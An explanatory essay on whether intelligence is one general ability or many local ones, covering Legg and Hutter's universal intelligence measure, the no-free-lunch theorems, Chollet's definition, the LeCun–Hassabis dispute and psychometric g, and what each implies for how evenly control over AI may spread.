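# Is intelligence local or universal, and can it spread evenly?

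## What does it mean to call intelligence local or universal?

Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to achieve goals by using information. Scholars have disagreed for more than a century about whether it is one general ability that a mind can apply to almost any task, or a collection of separate abilities, each with its own tasks, tools and cultural setting. They also disagree about whether it resides in single minds or in groups of people together with the tools and customs they share. Capable artificial intelligence (AI) has made both disputes practical, because people draw conclusions from them about whether a few actors or many will end up with advanced AI.

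The terms "local" and "universal" are ambiguous. Calling intelligence local can mean that it is narrow in breadth, as when skill at chess doesn't help with cooking; that it has a particular location, as when a hospital's surgical skill resides in the whole operating team; or that it is unevenly distributed, so that few people have it. Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others.

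### Breadth, location and distribution

Breadth is how many kinds of task a mind or system can do or learn to do. A pocket calculator does long division faster than any person but can do nothing beyond arithmetic. An ordinary adult divides slowly, but can also book a train, calm a child and learn to use a new phone. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, similarly define intelligence as more general the wider the range of goals and environments in which it succeeds. On their account breadth comes in degrees, with no sharp break between narrow and general. Humans are narrow too, by some standards. They cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all their plans fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that nobody can weigh every possible goal and environment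 on a single scale without arbitrary choices. This is a bolder claim, and some formal definitions of intelligence attempt such a weighting.

Location is whether an ability resides in one mind or system, or in a group with its tools and culture. When a cook knows a recipe by heart, that ability resides in one person. A restaurant's ability to serve eighty dinners on a Saturday depends on several cooks, the waiters' written orders, the suppliers and a row of ovens, and probably no one there could do it alone.

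Distribution is how evenly an ability, or control over it, is spread across people, firms or countries. In most towns, nearly every adult can make a phone call, but perhaps only two people can repair a lift.

Location and distribution are different questions, though they are easy to confuse because both seem to be about "one or many". For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuit patterns on computer chips. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, and the company developed the optics of its newest machine jointly with another firm, Carl Zeiss SMT. Presumably no single person among all these could build such a machine, so the ability resides in a very large group, but one company holds it. An argument that intelligence belongs to groups therefore does not by itself show that power is spread out.

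### Four cases

An ability's breadth (how many kinds of task it serves) is logically independent of its distribution (how many people have it). Some broad abilities are common and others are rare, and the same is true of narrow abilities.

| | Widely held | Held by few |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Literacy today | Literacy through most of history; a leading AI model that its developer keeps private |
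| Narrow | Arithmetic by calculator; chess by computer program | The most advanced chip lithography |

Literacy counts as a broad skill, though it might look like a single one, because people learn so many other skills through it. As Our World in Data's *Literacy rate* (2025) puts it, children learn to read so that they can read to learn. The United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs' *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* puts adult literacy at 88% in 2024, up from 86% in 2015. Literacy is still unevenly spread, though. The same source counts 739 million adults and young people without basic literacy, two-thirds of them women, with the largest numbers in sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and Southern Asia. The United Nations Development Programme's *The words that change lives* still used the 739 million figure in September 2026.

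According to Our World in Data, only a tiny elite could read and write for much of recorded history. The distribution of literacy has changed enormously since then, but the ability itself has hardly changed. Reading was about as broad an ability when scribes and clergy had it nearly to themselves as it is now, so it did not spread because it became narrower.

Calculators and chess programs are narrow forms of intelligence that are widely held, since an ordinary phone can run both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses them as examples of machines that already outperform people within a narrow domain.

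Chip lithography is the opposite case. A lithography machine projects light through a blueprint of a circuit, shrinks the image and prints it on a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths of light print smaller structures, and the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) for their finest layers. ASML describes itself as "currently the world's only manufacturer of EUV lithography systems". It may eventually have a rival. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing sources, that China had built a prototype EUV system, though one still years from production.

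Logical independence is a weak result. Height and weight are logically independent, yet tall people tend to be heavier. The breadth of intelligence could likewise make its distribution more even or less even, and there are two well-known inferences that it does.

The compounding inference assumes that intelligence is a single capacity that its holder can use to improve it further. Whoever has slightly more of it than the rest can then improve it faster, so a small lead grows with each round.

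The dispersal inference starts from the idea that "intelligence" is a name for many local abilities, each of which somebody has to improve in its own setting. No single project can improve them all at once, and a project that is ahead in one area still needs what others have achieved elsewhere, so no project can get far ahead of the others overall.

One well-known source of the compounding inference is a 1965 passage by I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving humans behind. This does not imply a local takeoff, a rapid rise in which one project leaves all the others behind, so the case for one needs a separate argument.

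*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contains a more recent version, in which the advantages of AI "compound rather than diminish over time". It gives different reasons, though, citing firms that gain from their stocks of data and computing power, and a cloud computing market that has consolidated around a few providers. Both reasons would apply equally if intelligence were a set of unrelated skills, so a finding that AI is becoming concentrated would not by itself confirm that intelligence is one thing.

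ASML is also a counterexample to the dispersal inference. EUV lithography is about as specialised as an ability can be, yet no one has caught up with ASML. A narrow ability can also bring a lot of influence if everyone else depends on it. Literacy was a broad ability, and its elite could not keep it to themselves. The difference seems to lie less in breadth than in how easily each ability can be copied. A person who can read can teach another with modest effort and loses nothing by it, while a machine that relies on thousands of suppliers is extraordinarily hard to reproduce. Whether AI is more like literacy or EUV lithography depends on what an AI model is made of.

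### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, for example a question into an answer or a description into a picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a modern model as layers of small, connected information-processing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and what the model can do depends on their final values.

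Training finds those values. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly better. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer then refines the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a checker can confirm as correct. This stage needs less calculation but much more human labour.

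Running a model means using the finished program to calculate an output from an input. Specialists call this inference, though it is unrelated to logical inference. Most people who use AI do only this.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, though people in the industry also use the word for the chips and data centres. Training requires an enormous amount before anyone gets a useful answer. Running the model requires far less each time, but the total grows with the number of users. The compute used for running models has also come to matter more lately, because developers have found that models do better on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming when they generate intermediate steps before the final answer, and those steps add to the compute each question requires.

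The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the data, staff and compute for a leading system built from scratch together cost hundreds of millions of US dollars. Making a second copy costs almost nothing by comparison, because the finished model is a very large file of numbers. A top AI model is therefore hard to produce, like an EUV machine, but easier to duplicate than literacy, which takes years to teach. Running a copy still costs money because it needs suitable chips, but the main obstacle to spreading an existing model is that its developer may keep the file private.

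A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. It stops being one when better models appear, even though its own abilities have not changed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do roughly the full range of mental tasks that people do. Definitions of AGI vary, and a frontier model can be the best in the world without meeting any of them.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a fairly strict standard for the term, requiring the developer to provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A user of a closed model types text into an interface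 and gets text back, but can't tell whether the hidden procedure in between includes several models or filters.

Companies that keep a model's weights private offer different degrees of access. Some let people use the model only through an app. Others also let outside programmers send it requests from their own software, or adapt it with further training while the weights stay on the company's computers. Open-weight models are also less open than open-source ones. Developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code, and Meta attached restrictive licence conditions to its Llama models.

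### Using, owning and controlling

Using an AI system means getting it to do tasks. Owning one means holding the legal rights to the model, or to the machines it runs on, and usually receiving the income. Controlling one means being able to decide how it behaves, who may use it and on what terms, and whether it keeps running. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control more narrowly and technically, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. For questions about power, the definition must also include the ability to decide who gets access.

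People who talk about "democratising AI" often conflate these. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found four goals under that phrase: letting more people use AI, help develop it, share its profits, and have a say in its governance. They warn against equating democratisation with access and show that the goals can conflict. If the public wants some kinds of system restricted, then giving the public its say means fewer people can use or build on them. People can also benefit from a system they can't use. In one of the paper's examples, a small group of designated researchers operates a drug discovery tool that would be dangerous if widely available, and the medicines go to anyone who needs them.

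*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) describes access to closed models as a lease, in which the owner keeps control. It also compares large AI systems to nuclear power, as something run centrally that only powerful entities can operate. That is right about closed models but too strong for open-weight ones. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), anyone who downloads an open-weight model can copy it, alter it, run it independently and pass it on, and the developer can neither monitor this nor revoke access. Each holder controls a copy but does not gain the means to make a better one, so the nuclear comparison still partly applies. Holders depend on whoever can afford to train the next model and chooses to publish it.

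Ownership and control can also be separate. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta granted access to the weights of its first LLaMA model case by case, mainly to academic researchers, and that someone leaked them about a week later. Meta still owned the model but no longer decided who could run it. Governments can have control without ownership. Reuters notes that the United States has barred China from buying ASML's EUV machines, although ASML is neither American nor state-owned.

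*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which deals with human rights in the European Union, regards concentrated power as most harmful when the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate the conditions, change providers or obtain a review. For people who own no part of AI systems, control means being able to do these fairly ordinary things. The paper also grants that the few companies that control computing power, data and models can use that position to make advanced capabilities widely available, so AI can be widely used while control over it remains concentrated.

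Evidence on how widely AI is distributed may measure how many people use it but not who controls it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI. That number would be the same whether one company owned every model or a thousand did, and it doesn't show whether any of those people could keep their system running after its owner decided to switch it off.

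## Can any mind be good at every task?

The broadest possible mind would do well at every task. Whether such a mind could exist, even in theory, depends on what counts as a task and how much weight each task gets. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to settle this with a formula meant to apply to any agent, whether a person, a fly or a computer program.

### A score for every possible mind

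In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed experts' informal definitions of intelligence into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats.

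One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. Each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up (none, one or two) and keeps both coins after a right guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. A more intelligent agent would keep count of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out biased. Legg and Hutter think that nearly any game, test or practical problem fits this form.

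Their formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
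- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests already rely on it. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58 next.

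By this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very little intelligence, because it does extremely well in one environment and badly in nearly all the others. A crude program that mostly repeats whichever action has so far brought the most reward scores higher, since it gets a little reward in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would rank. They suspect that a person might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for input from the human senses. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

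Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. To know K(μ), one has to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run on with no sign of whether they will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a workable substitute and conceded that turning the definition into a practical test is "not straightforward". Legg and Hutter had accepted this gap between definition and test from the start. They argue that mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant pattern, even though nobody can check for every possible pattern.

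Hutter himself raised a more damaging objection. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which the theory calls the "reference machine". This matters little for complexity alone, because a translator between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can drastically change an agent's intelligence score. They describe an environment where the agent's first action brings either the maximum reward for ever or nothing for ever. A contrived reference machine can give this single environment 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent that starts with the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. Similar constructions in the paper make AIXI score close to the minimum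 and the policy "do nothing" score close to the maximum.

These machines look rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but they found no neutral way to say which machine is natural. One could require a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. So this serious attempt to weigh all goals and environments on one scale still depends on arbitrary choices, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim any such attempt must.

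### The no-free-lunch theorems

If one averages performance uniformly over all possible problems of a particular type, no algorithm does better than any other, including one that guesses at random. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for optimisation, the search for the best of many options, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Wolpert proved similar theorems about learning from examples, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the common core of these results.

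A small example shows why. Suppose a corridor has three doors, A, B and C, each either locked or open. Someone tries A and B and then has to predict C. In learning theory, the doors are three inputs, "locked or open" is a yes-or-no output, and each possible corridor is a function from inputs to outputs. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions. The table compares three rules for predicting C: copy B, say the opposite of B, or always say "locked".

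| Door A | Door B | Door C | Copy B | Opposite of B | Always "locked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| locked | locked | locked | right | wrong | right |
| locked | locked | open | wrong | right | wrong |
| locked | open | locked | wrong | right | right |
| locked | open | open | right | wrong | wrong |
| open | locked | locked | right | wrong | right |
| open | locked | open | wrong | right | wrong |
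| open | open | locked | wrong | right | right |
| open | open | open | right | wrong | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight corridors. Any other rule would do equally well, because for every result at A and B, C is locked in one corridor and open in the other.

Suppose that the caretaker always locks either all the doors or none. Then only the first and last rows, which are the constant functions, can occur, so copying B is always right and saying the opposite is always wrong. Copying can also help when the caretaker is less strict. If the two uniform corridors each have probability 1/4 and the other six share the remaining half equally, copying is right two-thirds of the time.

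The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats the others across all conceivable worlds, counted equally, but a learner could still cope with nearly everything in a world with regularities. Counting all worlds equally is strange because most of them have no pattern to learn. If we write each world as a long string of bits, fewer than one in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, because there are too few short programs.

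The no-free-lunch theorems don't prove that no general-purpose algorithm can exist, although *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* observes that people often cite them as proof. The same paper shows that some algorithms do beat others if simpler problems are more probable, though the ideal ones it describes are computable only in the limit. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that the theorems don't apply to their own measure of intelligence, because it doesn't weight environments equally.

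*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI, have built-in biases that suit this structure. These claims are about the world and particular programs, so only evidence can settle them. The no free lunch theorem is equally compatible with one learner mastering most useful tasks and with each trade needing its own learner.

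### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had a different complaint about how his field measured intelligence. Most tests looked at how well a system performed some task, but *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can improve performance without making the system more intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. Chollet describes a program that is little more than a giant table of situations in a video game, with an action stored for each. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar one in the table and takes the same action. With enough entries it could master the game, but no number of entries for that game would let it do anything else.

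Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. This efficiency is relative to the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the practice it gets) and how far the new situations differ from those it has practised on. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

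His formal version separates the learner from the "skill program" it writes for a task. The learner revises the program during training, and then a frozen copy is tested. A chess computer like Deep Blue is only the frozen program. The intelligence was in the engineers who wrote it and could have written a different one.

Chollet's measure is quite different from a count of skills because it considers how little an agent needs to acquire them. If two people each speak five languages, but one needed twenty years of lessons and the other needed three, his measure would give them different scores. Legg and Hutter's measure is based on what an agent can achieve. It rewards learning, because the agent has to find out what kind of environment it is in, but it makes no deduction for knowledge the agent had at the start. When they considered an agent that works from an absurdly large table of ready-made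 answers, they replied that "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient".

Chollet doesn't think human intelligence is universal either. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, a task that resembles everyday navigation. When asked to find the longest route through the same points, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The arithmetic is no harder, so the difference presumably comes from what human brains evolved to do. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved on the savanna and can also swim and climb mountains, but could not survive on Venus.

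Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree, but he always ties it to a scope, the range of tasks under consideration. He picks the tasks that matter to humans because he thinks people can't yet meaningfully assess any other scope. He acknowledges that valuing one scope over another is subjective.

He also built a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its coloured-grid puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count a few things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may end up measuring aptitude for that class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favourable to the definition but questions whether the sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Chollet would probably not mind the second criticism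 much, since he says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful.

### LeCun and Hassabis

These questions led to a public quarrel in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, where he said "we suck at it" because humans lack the speed and memory to search through enough possible moves. He had already called AGI a misnomer for the same reason in a February 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes.

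Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted the no-free-lunch point that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he wrote that, in principle, a general system with enough time, memory and data can learn anything computable "in the Turing Machine sense". He regards both the human brain and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. He also found it amazing that humans had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

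Both examples are weaker than they look. Computers' victories at chess show that human skill at one task is far below the maximum, but not how many different tasks a person can learn. Someone who plays chess badly by a computer's standards may still have learned bridge and tax law too. And no single brain designed the 747, so it is at least as much evidence of what large groups can do over generations as of what one brain can do.

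Despite their dispute, the two men agreed that the AI of the day fell short of human-level intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos the following month, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI and LeCun denied that large language models were a path to it.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They measure progress by how fast a system picks up new skills. They say this comes closest to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call such an ability general and see no reason to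 use human performance as the standard.

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and they find that every popular definition fails at least one of these criteria. They argue that Legg and Hutter's is unachievable because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. They call Chollet's inconsistent because he describes human thinking as general only "in a limited sense", which they consider a contradiction. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Goldfeder and colleagues object that testing this would take an endless list of tasks.

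Goldfeder and colleagues begin their case against Legg and Hutter with the no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't support their case because it assumes the equal weighting of tasks that Legg and Hutter avoided. Leike and Hutter proved that a finite program can come as close to the top score as one likes by storing enough of AIXI's actions in a table. That table would be impossibly large, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right about any machine someone could build. But the obstacle is then a shortage of resources, which requires a separate argument.

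They argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks should do better at them. They cite AlphaFold, which made great advances in predicting the shapes of proteins because its developers designed and trained it for that task. They think an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either.

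This argument is plausible when tasks compete for the same resources, but often they don't, as with literacy and the many skills that build on it. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they conflict. They also allow that a generalist might match the specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each query to the part of the model best suited to it. Some AI models already work this way, so a single system can be specialised internally and still do many things for its users.

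The definition of SAI uses the word "useful" to exclude an infinite number of pointless tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful, mentioning economic value and social agreement as options. They say the choice hardly affects their argument, but it does affect any ranking of two minds. A system that quickly learns to design drugs could rank above or below one that quickly learns to care for the elderly, depending on which task is considered more useful. Legg and Hutter had to make a similar choice when they picked a reference machine, as did Chollet when he picked a scope.

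### What the dispute is about

Much of the disagreement is about what "general" means. LeCun uses it for a mind that is good at all possible tasks, and no one in the debate believes that humans are like that. Hassabis uses it for a mind that could learn any computable task if it had unlimited time, memory and data. The two sides otherwise agree on a good deal. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of things.

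The proposed change of name is also mostly a matter of wording. A machine that could learn to outdo people at every human task would meet most definitions of AGI once it had learned them. If only one company had such a machine, its advantage would be the same whether people called the machine general or adaptable. LeCun's view that intelligence is specialised therefore does not guarantee that power over AI will be spread out.

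The remaining disagreement is about learning with limited means. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they doubt, its finite memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. How much this matters depends on the problems. For example, thirty switches wired to a lamp can be set in just over a billion ways. If the lamp follows no pattern, a learner has to try every setting, which takes about 34 years at one per second. If the lamp depends on just one switch, five well-chosen settings are enough to identify it, because each can rule out half of the remaining candidates.

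Both lamps are learnable in Hassabis's sense, but only the second is learnable in an afternoon. We could accept his claim and still know very little about what a given mind will ever manage to learn. LeCun's side could also be right about the tiny sliver, but that would make little practical difference if most tasks people care about are like the second lamp. We don't yet know how many of them are, or whether a single learner can find the pattern in most of them as efficiently as a specialist would.

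They also disagree about which machines could do this. Goldfeder and colleagues expect more from systems that learn an internal model of how the world works than from language models that produce text one piece at a time, because small errors in such text build up. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and nothing corrects the mistakes, a chain of 100 steps is right only about 37% of the time. This calculation stops applying once a model can detect and fix its own mistakes.

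## Is human intelligence one ability or many?

Whether a single learner can master most useful tasks is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied humans longer than any other learner. After more than a century of mental testing, psychologists agree on the main pattern in the scores but still disagree about what causes it.

### Spearman's finding

The British psychologist Charles Spearman claimed in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) to have found a way to measure intelligence itself. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, he noticed from school grades that children who did well in one kind of mental work tended to do well in the others.

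Psychologists express such tendencies as correlations. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Nearly all mental tests correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes it as one of the most replicated findings in psychology. Even so, if two tests correlate at 0.5 and scores follow the usual bell curve, a third of the people in the top half on one test are in the bottom half on the other.

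Spearman explained the pattern by supposing that every test draws on one general factor, g, and on a factor specific to that test. The following table of invented correlations shows how to extract g.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

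Each test has a "loading", its correlation with g. If two tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. To find the loading for vocabulary, we multiply its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, then divide by the correlation between those two tests: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The loadings of the other two tests cancel out, so 0.64 is the vocabulary loading squared, and the loading is 0.8. Using digit memory in place of puzzles gives the same answer: 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64. We would expect this agreement if a single factor were enough to explain the correlations. Real tables never fit this neatly, so statistical software looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the correlations.

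A test's squared loading is the share of its variance (how much people's scores differ) that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic, 36% for puzzles and 25% for digit memory, or about 44% on average. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in real intelligence tests and also predicts school achievement, job performance and income.

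### A hierarchy of abilities

That leaves roughly half of the variance, some of which also follows a pattern. Two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a test of mentally rotating shapes, even after allowing for g. Most psychometricians, the psychologists who specialise in measurement, now use a hierarchy called the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. The bottom level consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or remembering a string of digits. These cluster into broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned), visual processing and auditory processing. The broad abilities also correlate positively with one another, so g goes at the top.

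In this picture, human intelligence is both one ability and many. Of two people with the same g, one may be good with words and bad with maps, and the other the reverse. The three psychologists the model is named after disagreed about whether g belongs at the top of it. John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data, kept g, while John Horn thought that the broad abilities were real and g was not.

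They agree that g can be calculated but disagree about what it means. As *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* recounts, Spearman thought that g reflected a kind of mental energy, and later researchers proposed mental speed and other basic processes. These explanations all treat g as a cause of test scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* contrasts them with the view that g is a consequence of the scores, as a share index is a consequence of share prices. Similarly, cars that accelerate quickly also tend to have good brakes and comfortable seats, so one could calculate a general factor of car quality even though no single part of the car produces all these qualities.

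The g factor also describes differences between people, not the breadth of any one mind. If everyone could learn every task equally well, all minds would be extremely broad, but there would be no g because people's scores would not differ.

### Two ways to get g without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that unrelated abilities can produce the same pattern of correlations. In his sampling model, the mind has many independent modules, and each test draws on some of them.

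Suppose there are ten modules. We roll ten dice for each person, and each die gives the strength of one module. Each test score is the sum of five dice. The five are chosen at random, separately for each test, but are the same for everyone who takes it. Each die in one test has a 50% chance of also being in another, so two tests share 2.5 dice on average. All the dice vary equally and independently, so the correlation between two tests is the fraction of dice they share, and the average correlation is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5.

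Correlations between individual pairs of tests vary around this. Any first test can be paired with 252 possible second tests. Of these, 200 share two or three dice with it, which gives a correlation of 0.4 or 0.6, and only one shares none. Nearly every correlation is therefore positive, although the modules are unrelated.

The scores have a general factor, g, which is each person's total over all ten dice rather than the result of any single die. This total correlates at about 0.71 with every test, so it accounts for half the variance, which is in the middle of the range that psychologists find in real people. It would also help predict scores on any new test of the same type.

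*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* says that researchers largely ignore sampling theory although it is "not easily dismissed". The theory implies that tests would not correlate if each measured exactly one process, but such tests seem impossible to make. This protects the theory from its most direct test, which does not count in its favour. A later version by Kovacs and Conway treats the processes less equally, with most tests drawing on a few general-purpose ones, such as those that control attention, as well as on more specialised ones.

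The other alternative is based on how children develop. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed that abilities begin unrelated and become correlated because they help one another grow. They called this mutualism, after species that benefit each other, and adapted equations ecologists use for animal populations. For example, a child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean.

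In a simplified version with two abilities, each has a limit that it would reach alone, and each gets some help from the other. If the help has a strength of 0.3, growth stops when

vocabulary = its own limit + 0.3 × reasoning

reasoning = its own limit + 0.3 × vocabulary

A child whose limits for vocabulary and reasoning are both 10 ends up with 14.3 for each ability. A child with a limit of 20 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning ends up with 25.3 for vocabulary and 17.6 for reasoning. She reasons better than the first child, although their limits for reasoning are identical. Across many children whose two limits are unrelated but vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 0.55.

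The compounding inference assumes that a single capacity helps improve itself. Here, separate abilities raise one another, but they still level off. Raising the limit for vocabulary by one point adds 1.1 points to vocabulary and 0.33 to reasoning, and then growth stops again. Growth would continue without limit only if each point of one ability added at least a full point to the other.

Some direct evidence supports mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with better vocabulary improved more in reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single g, and better than "investment" theory, in which reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but knowledge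 doesn't improve reasoning. However, the study covers only two abilities, and its participants were old enough that the correlations could have formed long before. Something it did not measure, such as good teaching, could also have improved both abilities.

### Thurstone, Gardner and Sternberg

Thomson and van der Maas accepted the correlations and disputed their cause. Other psychologists argued that intelligence is plural in a stronger sense.

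In the 1930s, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave a large battery of tests to university students and found about seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number, spatial visualisation, memory and reasoning. He could find these with the same general method as Spearman because factor analysis does not dictate a unique set of factors, just as a map's grid lines can be drawn at any angle without moving the towns. Thurstone chose the set in which each test depended on as few factors as possible.

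There is good evidence for the primary abilities Thurstone proposed, and most of them survive in some form among the broad abilities of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, but the evidence that they are independent is poor. The students he tested were a select group, and selecting people by ability tends to weaken correlations. When he and his wife, Thelma Thurstone, tested schoolchildren, the primary abilities correlated with one another, and he accepted that a general factor might lie behind them.

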